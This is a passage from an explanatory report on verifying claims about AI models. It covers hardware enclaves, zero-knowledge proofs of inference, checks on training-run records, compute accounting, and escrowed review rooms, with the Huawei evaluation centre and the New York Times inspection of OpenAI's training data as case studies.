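To rely on an attestation, the panel must trust the processor that signs it. If the chip maker left a flaw in the design, or someone copied its signing keys, a false attestation could pass all three of Bicakci's checks. The panel must also trust the firmware, the low-level software that starts the machine before the test program loads. The GPT-2 pilot relied on AMD and Nvidia hardware, and on Microsoft and Nvidia services to check the attestations. Taking a few chips home and dismantling them would not help much, because modern processors are so hard to inspect.

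An enclave's security also depends on who has physical custody of the machine. In the Gemini pilot, Google supplied both the model and the cloud, so the evaluators' secret prompts were inside equipment that Google controlled. Enclaves are meant for this situation, but researchers have broken several commercial designs. A panel therefore can't treat an attestation as conclusive when a determined host has sole access to the hardware.

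Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the test on enclaves from several makers. Suppose, for illustration, that two designs each have an independent 5 per cent chance of being broken. An attacker would have to break both to forge matching results, and the chance of that is 0.25 per cent. But breaking either one would be enough to steal the weights, so the chance of theft rises from 5 per cent with a single design to almost 10 per cent. Using both gives the panel more confidence in the score but puts the developer's secrets at greater risk, a familiar conflict between authentication and certification.

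Another difficulty is that the largest models do not fit in the protected memory of a single enclave, as Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Trusting What You Cannot See*. In their system, the developer runs the model on ordinary hardware, saves the numbers that pass between blocks of layers, and commits to their fingerprints. The client later picks some blocks at random, and an enclave reruns only those. If a model had 16 blocks and the developer had tampered with one, checking four would catch it a quarter of the time. A developer who had substituted a different model would probably fail the check on any block. The weakness for a panel is that the developer can read its questions, because ordinary hardware processes them.

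RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes protecting a whole building instead. Its design divides the facility into strictly separated areas connected by data diodes, one-way links like the data barriers in the AVNG. Engineers would use mathematical methods to verify the most critical components. RAND says developers could build such a centre now with proven technology if they accepted limited connections, fixed software and restricted physical access. Those restrictions would be awkward for a commercial service but tolerable for an occasional test. A whole data centre could also presumably hold a model spread over many chips.

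RAND designed these centres to protect models from the most capable foreign governments, which mainly addresses the developer's fears. A panel would also need to be sure that the developer had not rigged the centre. It could ask to help design the centre and share control of access, as the UK–Norway team did on a much smaller scale with its instrument. The centres are still only a proposal. In *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), more than 20 industry leaders, officials and experts ranked wider use of enclaves fourth among the most important tasks in AI security, and a tamper-proof hardware module for storing weights eighth.

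### Proving the arithmetic

With a zero-knowledge proof, the panel would not need to trust any of this hardware. The developer runs the model on its own machines, and the panel checks the proof with software it can write itself. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes one of the fastest proof systems for language models. The system is not zero-knowledge, but it shows how the checking works.

Running a language model comes down to a very long list of additions, multiplications and similar steps. The developer records the result of every step, then commits to the whole record as well as to the weights. Each step gives an equation that must hold. Call the error in the first equation e₁, the error in the second e₂, and so on. In an honest run they are all zero, but checking them one by one would take as long as running the model. In a simplified version of the method, the panel waits until the developer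 has committed to the record, picks a random number r, and asks for proof that

e₁ + e₂r + e₃r² + … + eₙrⁿ⁻¹ = 0

If any error is nonzero, at most n − 1 values of r can satisfy this equation, because a polynomial of degree n − 1 has at most n − 1 roots. Sable uses a range of about 2¹²⁴ possible values for such numbers, so with a million equations, a cheating developer has less than one chance in 10³¹ of passing. Real systems use more elaborate versions so that the panel doesn't have to compute the whole sum.

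Proof systems use arithmetic in which numbers wrap round at a fixed limit, as hours do on a 12-hour clock, where 7 + 6 equals 1. A wrong answer could therefore satisfy an equation, so Solberg had to show that no quantity in the calculation could grow large enough to wrap round at Sable's limit of about 2.1 billion.

The panel doesn't have to pick r, because the developer can calculate it from a fingerprint of the committed record and can't steer the result towards a convenient value. Anyone can then check the proof later without the weights, so unlike the marble game, it can convince outsiders. To make the proof zero-knowledge, the developer also mixes in random numbers that hide the recorded values, much as the host's preload hides a warhead's image.

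For the panel with 500 secret questions, though, a proof solves only half of the problem, because the developer has to read the questions to run the model on them. The developer can't switch to a better-prepared model for this test because of its earlier commitment, but the panel can't safely use the questions again. The panel would also normally see the model's answers, unless the proof covered the scoring as well. Cryptographers can in principle run a model on encrypted questions, but Bicakci calls this impractical by several orders of magnitude for models of this kind.

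### Proving times and model sizes

In February 2026, Pal, Zahran and colleagues considered zero-knowledge proofs infeasible for large models (*Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs*). In April, Bicakci called them computationally prohibitive for models with tens of billions of parameters. By November, Solberg had reported proofs for models of that size and larger.

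| System | Model | Reported proving time | Hides the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | 13 billion parameters | Under 15 minutes per inference | Yes |
| zkGPT (2025) | GPT-2 | About 22 seconds | Yes |
| FlashProve-Next (2026) | Qwen3-0.6B, 0.6 billion parameters | 450 seconds | Yes, but part of the security proof is unfinished |
| Sable (2026) | Qwen2.5-32B, 32 billion parameters | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | No |
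| FlashProve (2026) | Llama 4 Maverick, 400.7 billion parameters | About 9 seconds per 1,024 tokens | Yes |

The times are not directly comparable because the teams used different hardware and proved different amounts of text. The FlashProve-Next figure comes from the paper of that name (Song, 2026), and the others come from Solberg. FlashProve is a separate system from Anthropic, and Solberg's account of it comes from a competitor, though it credits FlashProve with several advantages over Sable. Llama 4 Maverick is also easier to prove than its size suggests, because it uses only about 16 billion of its parameters for each token.

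Some published figures are weaker evidence than they look. *NanoZK* (2026) gives times for a GPT-2-sized model on graphics processors, but clearly labels them as projections from smaller tests on ordinary processors. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* cites a 2025 preprint that claims 150 seconds per token for a model with 8 billion parameters, with no description of the experimental set-up.

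FlashProve comes closest to what the panel needs. By default, each proof covers only the model's most likely next token, which is enough for a multiple-choice answer. At the speed Solberg reports, one H100 could prove the answers to 500 questions of 1,024 tokens each in about an hour and a quarter. FlashProve can also check every token of a longer, stored reply, but only against a looser standard, and it does not check the random sampling usually used to generate text.

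Sable covers whole replies, including the random choices. Proving 500 exchanges of 4,096 tokens would take about 13 hours on one graphics processor and cost about $32. However, each proof reveals a little about the calculation. Solberg estimates that someone could recover closed weights after about 20,000 proofs, or 40 runs of a 500-question test with one proof per question. He therefore recommends the current version only for models whose weights are already public.

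*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) emphasises that checking a proof takes far less computation than making one. A single processor core can check a Sable proof of 4,096 tokens in 19 seconds. Making the proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the model on the same text. Trask and colleagues put the slowdown from a graphics-processor enclave at under 5 per cent. A developer could accept the slowdown from making proofs for an occasional test but would hardly want it for every customer's request.

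Zero-knowledge proofs are still harder to produce for frontier models. Developers generally don't disclose the sizes of these models, many of which write long chains of reasoning before they answer. Even for the small Gemini model in the 2026 pilot, Epoch AI allowed up to 16,000 tokens of reasoning, about 16 times the length of the text in FlashProve's tests. Sable took 398 seconds to prove one sequence of 16,384 tokens, so 500 such sequences would take a little over two days on one graphics processor. Nobody has published a zero-knowledge proof for a leading closed model on a test of that length.

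Exact proofs also require exact arithmetic. Models normally run with rounded decimals, and the results can vary slightly with the hardware and with how the operator groups requests. Sable and FlashProve replace the model with a version that uses only whole numbers. Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B picks the same most likely token as the original 86.3 per cent of the time. On two other models, the change altered MMLU scores by no more than 1.6 percentage points.

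### The tested file and the deployed model

With an attestation or a proof, the panel can be confident that a known program, working on a file with a known fingerprint, produced a given output. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) call this computational integrity in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*. The attestation or proof does not show that the questions were good or that the file is the model the public uses. The panel is like an inspector who has carefully measured one warhead but does not know which warheads are on the missiles.

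Schnabl and colleagues propose extending the enclave to ordinary customers. Before each session, the customer's enclave would look up the audited fingerprint in a public log and load only the matching weights. Each reply would come with an attestation linking it to the audited model and its score. The deployed file may legitimately differ from the tested one, for instance if the enclave could hold only a compressed copy. An enclave would then compress the model and sign a statement linking the two fingerprints. This would show where the compressed file came from, but the two versions could still behave differently, as the MMLU scores suggest.

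Song wants developers to supply proofs for individual replies without changing how they normally run their models. A fingerprint of the weights would not be enough, because a commercial service also adds hidden instructions and sets how long the model may reason, and customers can check neither. Even a complete proof would cover only the reply it came with, so a developer could attach valid proofs to every reply it gave the panel and its paying customers while running a different model internally.

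## Confirming how a model was trained without seeing code or data

An attestation or a zero-knowledge proof can link a reply to a particular file of weights. Neither shows how the developer made the file. Training takes weeks or months on thousands of chips, but the finished weights contain no reliable record of how much computing or which data the developer used. To check a developer's claims about either, a panel needs a history of the training run, and usually only the developer has one. Even a perfect history of one run does not show whether the developer left out other runs.

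*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, separates two problems. The inspector has to establish that the declared work happened as declared and followed the rules, and also that the host did no other large-scale work, either on chips the inspector knows about or in hidden data centres. A host that wants to cheat will target the weaker of the two checks.

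Take the claim "this model came from this declared run, and the run stayed below the compute limit." As *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) explains, a limit can apply to the total number of operations or to the speed at which a group of chips performs them. The example here uses a total, and its numbers are invented. The limit is 3.5 × 10²⁵ operations. The host declares a model with 200 billion weights, trained on 25 trillion tokens. A standard estimate for language models is six operations per weight per token, which gives

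6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × (2.5 × 10¹³) = 3 × 10²⁵

The host says the run took 100 days on 10,000 chips. If all this is true, the run was within the limit.

### Committing to the training record

In 2021, Jia and colleagues proposed "proof-of-learning". A developer saves checkpoints (snapshots of the model during training), and someone else later repeats the training between a few of them to see whether it produces the same weights. Yonadav Shavit adapted the idea in 2023 for rules on large training runs. His proposal included chips that would log information about the weights during training, so that inspectors could compare the logs with the host's account.

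*SciCheck* (2026), a framework for checking the training runs of scientists, specifies what the record should contain. It divides a run into segments with equal numbers of training steps. For each segment, the scientist saves the weights at the start and end, the internal state of the training program at the start, and a list of the batches of data used. The scientist then fingerprints these records, combines the fingerprints in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one fingerprint is left. Publishing that fingerprint commits the scientist to the whole record. With 30,000 segments, the scientist could later prove that any one of them belonged to the record by revealing about 15 other fingerprints.

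The host in the example would also need to commit to its training code and data. The inspector must choose which segments to check only after the host has committed, or the host could falsify the segments that won't be checked. SciCheck bases the choice on a random number that does not exist until after the commitment, such as the fingerprint of the next block in a blockchain.

The record requires a lot of storage. If each weight and its training state take up 12 bytes, one checkpoint of the example model fills 2.4 terabytes, and 30,000 of them fill 72 petabytes. SciCheck reduces the storage needed by choosing segments after each epoch (a full pass through the data) and letting the scientist delete the rest. Developers of large language models often use most of their data only once, so they would have to commit more often, perhaps every 100 segments. Deletion also destroys evidence that a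 panel might want if it became suspicious later.

### The arithmetic of 300 checks

Suppose 1 per cent of the segments are false, meaning that repeating them would not produce the weights the host recorded. A check of one randomly chosen segment has a 99 per cent chance of missing them. The chance that 300 independent checks all miss is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9 per cent, so the panel will find at least one false segment about 95 per cent of the time.

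This figure does not depend on the length of the run. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a 2026 working draft by Naci Cankaya, gives the same calculation for several sample sizes. The last column below adds the chance of finding a single false segment among the 30,000 in the example.

| Segments checked | 1% are false | 0.1% are false | One in 30,000 is false |
|---|---|---|---|
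| 100 | 63.4% | 9.5% | 0.3% |
| 300 | 95.1% | 25.9% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 99.996% | 63.2% | 3.3% |
| 3,000 | Almost 100% | 95.0% | 10% |

The 95 per cent figure holds only if the host could not predict or influence which segments were checked, and if checking a false segment always exposes it. If a check exposed a false segment only half the time, the chance of catching the host would fall to 78 per cent. The calculation also covers only the segments in the record, not undeclared work. The 95 per cent is the chance that the panel would have caught a host that had falsified 1 per cent of the record, not the probability that the host is honest.

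Repeating 300 of the 30,000 segments means redoing 1 per cent of the run. At the speed the host declared, this would take 100 days on 100 chips, or ten days on 1,000 chips. A panel could therefore use far fewer machines than the host, though still more than most universities own.

### Repeating a segment on a trusted cluster

To repeat a segment of training, the panel's computers need the weights, code and data that the host wants to hide. Baker and colleagues propose doing this on a small group of computers called a trusted cluster. The inspector supplies, guards and operates the machines so that the host cannot rig them. The host controls the room around them, blocks radio signals, searches people for storage devices when they leave, and supervises what appears on the screens. Only a verdict and a little other agreed information can leave the room.

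The inspector would like this cluster to use the same type of chip as the host's, because different chips can give slightly different results. But if the manufacturer is in the host's country, the inspector may suspect that it has hidden something in the chips. The inspector could instead have the host convert its code to run on hardware the inspector trusts, and accept some differences in the results. An expert told Baker and colleagues that imitating an AI chip in software would take about 10,000 times as much computing, so it would be practical only for very small tests.

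Even two chips of the same type may produce different results, because the order in which they add rounded numbers can vary between runs. The panel therefore needs a tolerance, as TRIS did for gamma-ray counts. *SciCheck* measures how far the repeated segment ends from the recorded weights and divides this by how far the weights moved during the segment. If the weights moved a distance of 10 and the repeat ended 0.1 away, the error would be 1 per cent.

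A host can cheat by keeping its changes within the tolerance. Suppose the limit is 5 per cent and the host secretly shifts the weights by 4 per cent of each segment's movement. Every check would pass, because each repeat starts from the weights the host recorded, which include all the earlier shifts. If the shifts all pointed the same way, 25 of them would add up to a whole segment's worth of unexplained training. A tighter limit would allow only smaller shifts, but more honest segments would fail. Baker and colleagues report that in some training experiments the random differences were small compared with the signs of cheating, but those experiments cannot show what tolerance a much larger run would need.

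The host could try to remove the differences. Cankaya argues that a panel can reproduce a model's arithmetic exactly if the host records the type of chip, the software versions, how it divided the work among chips and how many requests it processed together. He has demonstrated this for a small public model, Qwen3 4B, but only when the model was answering prompts. One reader of his draft objected that exactly repeating training would require control of every program involved, and that any software update could break it.

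### False records that pass most checks

Random checks are poor at finding a splice, in which a host joins the records of separate pieces of work. Suppose the host used 6 × 10²⁵ operations, well over the limit. It could declare the start and end of the run and leave out the middle. Every declared segment would repeat correctly except the one that jumps across the gap. As the table shows, 300 checks would find that segment only 1 per cent of the time.

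Running a low-compute test on every segment works better. In 2023, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud proposed ways to check which data a developer had used to train a model, and one of their tests looks for abrupt jumps in the weights. A host could hide a jump by spreading it over many segments, but random checks would then be more likely to find a false segment. If the host used 300 segments, or 1 per cent of the record, 300 random checks would have the usual 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. The low-compute test needs a measurement from every segment, so the panel would have to run it before the host deleted anything.

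A host might also choose the initial weights or the order of the data so that an apparently normal run leads to weights it obtained some other way. Choi and colleagues recommend setting both with random numbers that the inspector can check. They also propose testing whether each checkpoint shows signs of having memorised the data the host says it has just processed. Neither method has been proven to work, and Baker and colleagues note that researchers have run only limited experiments. Random ordering also doesn't suit reinforcement learning in which the model generates training data as it goes, because the host can't shuffle that data in advance.

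The code itself can cheat. A program could appear to train a model while copying finished weights that the host had hidden in the "training data". Repeating the segment would give exactly the recorded result, because the same program would copy the same weights again. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring the code to follow the usual mathematical form of training:

Wᵢ₊₁ = Wᵢ + u(g₁, …, gᵢ)

Here Wᵢ stands for the weights after step i. Each gradient, g, measures how small changes in the weights would affect the model's errors on a batch of data. The update rule, u, turns the gradients into a change in the weights. The inspector could limit u to a short program, such as one under 10,000 characters, and calculate the gradients independently. That would leave little room to hide finished weights in the update rule, so the inspector could focus on the code that runs the model and measures its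 errors.

These tests can support the claim that a model was trained on the declared data, but a host might have disguised forbidden material within that data. Baker and colleagues suggest looking for unusual statistical patterns, tracing samples to their sources and having another AI model inspect the data, but each method has weaknesses. For instance, a public dataset could already contain a hidden message when the host downloads it.

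### Accounting for the remaining chip time

Even if the declared run is genuine, the host might also have used the same chips for something else. Compute accounting compares how much work the chips could have done with how much the host declared.

Ten thousand chips running for 100 days provide 24 million chip-hours. Suppose each chip can perform at most 10¹⁵ operations a second, or 3.6 × 10¹⁸ an hour. No training run reaches the maximum, because chips spend time waiting for data and for one another. If the inspector thinks a competent developer could have reached 45 per cent of it, the declared run should have needed

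(3 × 10²⁵) ÷ (3.6 × 10¹⁸ × 0.45) = 18.5 million chip-hours

That leaves 5.5 million chip-hours unexplained, nearly a quarter of the total. At the same efficiency, the host could have used them for another 0.9 × 10²⁵ operations. If those operations went into the declared model, the true total would be 3.9 × 10²⁵, over the limit. But the host may have run its chips at 35 per cent efficiency, and then the declared work would account for all 24 million hours.

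Baker and colleagues suggest estimating the best efficiency achievable in practice and, if necessary, helping the host reach it. They also propose using analog sensors, which measure physical quantities such as power and temperature. A sensor on the power supply can show when a chip was active, but it can't directly count operations. The energy needed for each operation depends on the type of arithmetic, how often the chip fetches data from memory, and the chip's clock speed and temperature. While training Llama 3, Meta's engineers noticed that the speed varied by 1 to 2 per cent with the time of day.

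Training programs also repeat some calculations because that can be quicker than storing the results, so the chips may do more operations than the training method requires. Sensors might instead detect the pattern of power use that a declared job should produce. A cheating host could try to run the job in fewer chip-hours while imitating the pattern, and researchers do not know how well this would work.

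A host can also exaggerate its declared work to account for the spare hours. It might list nearly the same job twice, or submit code that includes calculations it never performed. Inspectors could search for duplicates and examine the code, but Baker and colleagues consider the extra calculations particularly hard to catch. They conclude that external sensors are best suited to agreements that can tolerate a fairly small share of undeclared computing. If a host's declared run is only 14 per cent below the limit, as in the example, this method may not be able to establish whether the host stayed under it.

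The largest uncertainty is chips the inspector doesn't know about. Baker and colleagues propose tracking random samples of AI chips from the factory until they are destroyed. They also rely on the people involved, because large projects are hard to keep secret. The published credits for OpenAI's GPT-4 list 287 contributors, and those for Google DeepMind's Gemini list 1,254. But a government could restrict a secret project to a small, loyal team, and such teams would be easier to assemble if AI did more of the engineering.

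### Tapping the cables between chips

Power readings show that a chip is busy but reveal little about what it is doing. A network tap, which copies the data passing through a cable, could give inspectors more specific evidence. If the traffic between chips does not match the declared run, the host may have run something else.

The amount of traffic makes this difficult. According to Baker and colleagues, connections between individual AI chips can carry terabytes a second, and connections between servers about 100 gigabytes a second. A tap that recorded everything would fill a one-terabyte drive in roughly 0.1 to 10 seconds, so inspectors would have to store random samples or process the data as it arrived. Taps between individual chips would also require changes to some of the most advanced and secret parts of the hardware. Taps between servers would be easier to install but would miss traffic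 between chips in the same server.

After recording the traffic, the inspector would still have to work out whether the data and low-level instructions in the cables came only from the declared training program. Baker and colleagues call this an unsolved problem.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes capturing traffic with a gateway device that processes everything entering and leaving a group of AI machines, with processors from mutually distrustful parties checking one another. The design is schematic. It does not check whether the declared work followed the rules, and it does not cover undeclared chips.

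### A neutral data centre or an audit room on site

In *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), Harack, Trager and colleagues, a large group led from Oxford, put several of these ideas into a plan for agreements between states. The parties would jointly build, inspect and secure a neutral data centre. Machines in the host's own data centres would produce commitments to the code, weights and data they used. The host would later send the secret files in encrypted form to the neutral centre, where computers would confirm that the files matched the commitments and test them against the rules.

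The host's machines could produce these commitments in secure enclaves, which some leading AI chips already support, or through new hardware in the network. Harack and colleagues think this network hardware might take as little as several months to design, build and install, whereas new security features inside AI chips would take years to reach enough machines. Using both methods would give the inspector two independent sources of evidence.

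The Oxford group judges that states could not verify rules on data-centre computing today but could after five years of serious effort. The forecast allows for developers spreading a training run over many small data centres and for governments using AI for secret work. It depends on governments paying for the research and accepting the inspections, and the group acknowledges many unanswered questions about the cost and difficulty of the network hardware.

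Cankaya's 2026 draft is more pessimistic about trust. He assumes that the United States and China, for example, will never both trust the same complex chip, even after inspecting it. Each side therefore relies on its own processors, and they jointly inspect only simple parts, such as glass splitters that send the same light signal down two fibres. Under his plan, secret data would never leave the host's site, even in encrypted form, whereas the Oxford plan sends it to a neutral centre.

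In Cankaya's system, the inspector's taps fingerprint the traffic entering and leaving a group of AI machines, and only the fingerprints leave the site. A splitter gives the host a copy of each outgoing message. The host calculates the same fingerprints from its own copy of the traffic to check whether the tap has added anything. The host also stores the original traffic, with a list of what each stretch should contain.

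The inspector later picks some fingerprints at random, and the host must bring the matching data into a sealed audit room on the same site. At least three small clusters there repeat the work, one trusted by the host, one by the inspector and one by a third party. Nothing comes out unless their results match. A mismatch triggers an investigation, which itself reveals a little information, so the parties would have to agree on how many mismatches to allow.

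Each side could still use powerful AI chips that it did not trust. A simple, trusted computer would send such a chip the inputs, withhold the host's claimed result, and compare that result with the chip's output. The chip could not repeat the claimed result unless someone found a way to send it to the chip. This resembles authenticating a warhead detector with an unmarked test sample.

Cankaya also suggests checking for spare memory that might hold an undeclared job. The inspector would fill a machine's memory with random data, then request random pieces of it. A machine that had kept some memory for other data would have to fetch the missing pieces from elsewhere and would answer late. He estimates that clearing a group of machines would take tens of minutes for their working memory and hours for their solid-state drives.

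The design works better for checking a model in use than one in training. When a model is in use, a user's question and the model's reply cross the boundary as a modest amount of text. During training, thousands of chips constantly exchange huge sets of numbers, so the inspector would have to put the whole cluster inside one boundary or tap much faster cables. A training run spread over several data centres would be even harder to check, though the inspector might randomly sample the traffic on the fibres between them.

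### What engineers have built so far

Most working prototypes cover small parts of the problem. *AIBoMGen* (2026) is a proof of concept that runs training jobs and produces a signed record of them, with fingerprints that reveal later tampering. It handles fairly simple models that sort or predict from tables and images. Developers have to trust the platform with the model and data they submit, and the record covers only the jobs they choose to submit.

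Cankaya describes several other experiments. The Verde system got identical results from a language model on different Nvidia processors by fixing the order of the calculations and using higher-precision numbers. Hausenloy and Li gave readings such as power use and temperature to an AI inspector based on Anthropic's Claude, which judged whether a machine was training a model or running one. Another team built a prototype checking device for the part of a system that releases results. Its circuit description is only 3,543 lines long, short enough that a mathematical proof of its correctness is plausible.

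None of these experiments checked a leading developer's training run. Nobody has built the neutral data centre in the Oxford plan or tested Cankaya's complete system. Engineers have not yet made the fixed-circuit device he wants to remove hidden messages from network traffic, and he knows of no demonstration that response times can reveal which server holds a piece of data. Baker and colleagues also list trusted clusters, suitable taps and sensors, tamper-proof enclosures and reliable tests for malicious code among the work still to do. They expect that determined hosts could get round the technical checks until engineers make substantial progress.

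Zero-knowledge proofs could eventually replace the audit room. Cankaya estimates that 100 processors, at the speed of the 2024 system zkLLM, could produce about 11,000 proofs a day for a model with 13 billion parameters. If all of them passed, the inspector could be 95 per cent confident that less than 0.028 per cent of the model's replies broke the rules. But these proofs check how a model answers requests, not how it was trained, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* still rates cryptographic proofs of training as needing research and development. Cankaya recommends verifying models in use first and relying on audits of finished models until methods for checking training are ready.

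## Escrow and inspection rooms for source code and training data

Engineers have not finished most of the technical checks on training, but courts and governments already have a cruder way to examine secret software. In escrowed review, a few people examine secret material held by a custodian or in a controlled room, with limits on what they may take out. A warhead information barrier keeps the secret inside a machine, whereas escrowed review lets people see it and relies on locked doors, contracts and the risk of punishment to protect it. Reviewers can notice problems that nobody thought to program a machine to look for, but they can also remember the secrets they read.

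Outsiders can get access to source code or training data through three main arrangements. The owner can deposit a copy with a custodian, who releases it only on agreed conditions. Software customers use such deposits in case a supplier goes out of business. Or the owner can keep the material and let reviewers visit a room it controls, as OpenAI has done in American copyright suits. A standing review centre with permanent staff may be more practical for products that change constantly. Britain has had one since 2010 for equipment from Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company.

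### A review centre that belonged to Huawei

The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre opened in Banbury, Oxfordshire, under an arrangement between Huawei and the British government, which was worried about Huawei equipment in critical networks. The centre belonged to Huawei's British subsidiary (HCSEC Oversight Board, 2019). American trade sanctions on that subsidiary disrupted the centre's work, so in November 2020 Huawei moved it to a new company that it also indirectly owned.

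Huawei owned the centre that reviewed its products. The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2021* describes the rules that limited the company's influence over the reviewers. The centre's 39 staff needed the same clearance as British intelligence officers, and new recruits worked under escort until they had it, typically for six months. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), a government agency, sponsored the clearances and approved the list of products to examine.

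The Oversight Board, set up in 2014, met four times a year and reported to the government's National Security Adviser. The head of the NCSC chaired it, a senior Huawei executive was deputy chair, and the other members came from government and the telecommunications industry. All the members, including the Huawei executive, agreed on the 2021 report, which had no confidential annex.

Each year the board also commissioned the accounting firm Ernst & Young to audit the centre's independence from Huawei's headquarters. The audit for 2020 found that the controls had worked, with four lapses. In one, Huawei was late in delivering six of the nine pieces of hardware the centre had requested. The auditors did not assess the reviewers' technical skill, the security of the building and its computers, or whether the arrangement made sense. The board reported a more serious problem, a contractual matter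 that had in practice limited the NCSC's freedom to choose which products the centre examined.

Reviewers worked with Huawei's source code, hardware and software, and could do their core work only inside the centre's secure rooms. In 2020, despite the pandemic, they produced 30 reports: 24 on individual products, five on phone companies' whole installations and one on software quality.

They found a great deal of bad engineering. The 2019 annual report, as quoted by the law firm Skadden (2019), described "serious and systematic defects" in Huawei's software engineering and security. The board did not attribute these defects to interference by the Chinese state. According to Converge Digest, the next report described a flaw of "national significance" in equipment already in use. In 2019 the centre also found that particularly poor code had caused critical weaknesses in Huawei's fixed-line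 equipment. Huawei corrected the weaknesses and rewrote some of the code. It also fixed every vulnerability the centre reported in 2020, but the board still saw no overall improvement in quality that year.

These reports are good evidence that reviewers paid by the host can produce damaging findings when a government controls their vetting and programme. They are weaker evidence that the centre would have caught a deliberate back door, because Huawei's code had many ordinary mistakes and a saboteur could make a back door look like one of them.

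The centre's work also depended on events outside its control. In July 2020 the NCSC advised phone companies to stop buying certain Huawei products because new American export rules might prevent the NCSC and the centre from giving enough assurance about those products.

### Matching the source code to the installed program

A more basic problem was that the reviewers read source code, while network equipment runs binaries, the machine instructions a compiler makes from source code. Tom's Hardware's *UK Report* explains that the board could not verify that the source code under review matched the code in the equipment. In theory, Huawei could have given the centre a clean version and shipped one with a back door. The same type of equipment could also run different versions of the software in different parts of a network.

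This is the initialization problem again, and for software there is a partial solution. Lamb (2021), in *Reproducible Builds*, presents a way to determine whether a binary corresponds to its source code. With a reproducible build, the same source code and the same tools always produce exactly the same binary, down to the last bit. A check on Huawei's equipment could work as follows:

1. Huawei gives the centre the source code and an exact list of the compiler, software libraries and settings it used.
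2. The centre builds the program on its own computer and calculates the binary's fingerprint.
3. A phone company calculates the fingerprint of the binary installed in its network.
4. If the fingerprints match, the network is running a program made from the source code that the centre reviewed.

Ordinary builds usually fail this test because, as *Lila* (2026) points out, they often give different results each time from the same source code. For instance, a compiler may write the time of the build into the file. Changing even one bit gives a completely different fingerprint, so comparing fingerprints can't distinguish a harmless timestamp from a back door.

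*Causes and Canonicalization of Unreproducible Builds in Java* (2025) describes a looser standard, the "accountable build", in which differences remain but the supplier documents and explains them. Similarly, the NCSC expected to be able to easily link Huawei's source code to the products in use and easily explain any differences. This is easier to achieve than an exact match, but someone has to judge every explanation, and a dishonest supplier could try to hide a malicious change among the harmless ones.

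Progress toward repeatable builds was slow. In an earlier annual report quoted by Capacity Media, the NCSC said it wanted them for every Huawei product in Britain. During 2020, ten years after the centre opened, Huawei supplied eight product builds that met the standard. It also promised to do the same for official releases of all the network products it sold in Britain from December 2020.

A reproducible build helps only if someone independent repeats it. *Reproducible Builds for Quantum Computing* (2025) notes that much important software is already reproducible, including the Chromium browser, but very few independent verifiers exist. Even an exact match between the supplier's binary and the reviewer's does not show that the source code is safe. If both used the same rigged compiler, both binaries will contain the same hidden instructions.

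An AI panel could use reproducible builds for the program that runs a model. Rebuilding the weights from the training code and data would mean repeating the whole training run, so the panel would have to rely on checking a sample of segments of that run.

### The inspection room in the *New York Times* case

In December 2023 the New York Times sued OpenAI for copying millions of its articles to build ChatGPT. The newspaper needed to know which articles were in the training data, and OpenAI would not hand the data over. The two sides negotiated rules for an inspection, and a judge in the US District Court for the Southern District of New York approved them in the *Stipulation and Order Re: Training Data Inspection Protocol* (2024). The order also covered the Daily News and other newspapers with a related suit.

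The inspection took place at OpenAI's offices in San Francisco or another secure location of its choice. The newspapers' lawyers and experts had to give five days' notice and could attend from 8:30 a.m. to 5 p.m. on working days. With prior notice, they could also leave automated searches running day and night. They worked on a secured laptop connected to a computer that held the training data. OpenAI supplied a directory of the data in advance. The newspapers could ask OpenAI to install extra software, and it could refuse only on reasonable grounds.

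Nobody could bring a phone, camera or storage device into the room. The reviewers could take notes on a separate computer, but they could not write them in code or copy training data into them. They could record file names and statistics such as the number of matches. At the end of each day, they copied the notes to a storage device while OpenAI's staff supervised.

To take out an extract for use in court, the reviewers saved it in a folder called "Print Request", along with its exact location in the data. OpenAI then had seven business days to either produce a copy or object that the request was excessive or improper. If the two sides could not agree, the newspapers could go to the judge.

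Every visitor had to qualify under the court's rules for "attorneys' eyes only" material and sign a non-disclosure agreement. The newspapers named each visitor five business days before their first visit. Visitors showed photo identification and signed a log. OpenAI could watch them from outside the room, but only to prevent copying. It also had to provide an unmonitored room nearby where they could talk and use the internet.

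In March 2025 the US District Court for the Southern District of New York approved almost identical terms for Microsoft, covering data used to refine OpenAI's models after their main training. Debevoise's *AI Discovery Battles Heat Up* (2025) reports that lawyers could see ChatGPT's source code only in a room with no internet connection. In a separate California suit brought by authors, the parties agreed to use a secure room and an isolated computer to inspect training data (Law360's *Order Lays Out Security Details For ChatGPT Discovery*, 2024).

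The order on OpenAI's data did not require the company to prove that the files in the room were the ones it had used for training, and provided no fingerprints or commitments to check them against. The newspapers relied on OpenAI's legal duty to produce the right files and on the court's power to punish the company if it did not. The lack of proof matters less when reviewers are looking for material they expect to find, because a single match shows that an article is in the data. A panel that had to confirm that a developer had *excluded* certain data would need to know that the files were complete.

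### Disruptions and a disputed deletion

In a joint letter to the judge in November 2024, The New York Times, Daily News and OpenAI gave opposing accounts of the first three weeks of the inspection. The newspapers complained of nearly a dozen disruptions in the first week and said OpenAI had refused or delayed some of their software and shut down searches in progress. Their lawyers and experts had spent 27 person-days in the room and found millions of the newspapers' works, but did not know how many more were there. The newspapers asked the judge to order OpenAI to identify the works itself.

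OpenAI replied that the newspapers' own consultants had probably caused the failures by overwhelming the system with badly written searches. It said that other plaintiffs' inspections had gone smoothly and that the disruptions had stopped once the consultants managed the computer's resources properly. It had installed hundreds of software tools and offered to run some of the searches itself.

Part of the difficulty is the amount of data, which OpenAI put at several hundred terabytes. Reading 300 terabytes once, at one gigabyte a second, would take about three and a half days, so an interruption could waste days of work. OpenAI also said it could not easily identify particular content in its own data.

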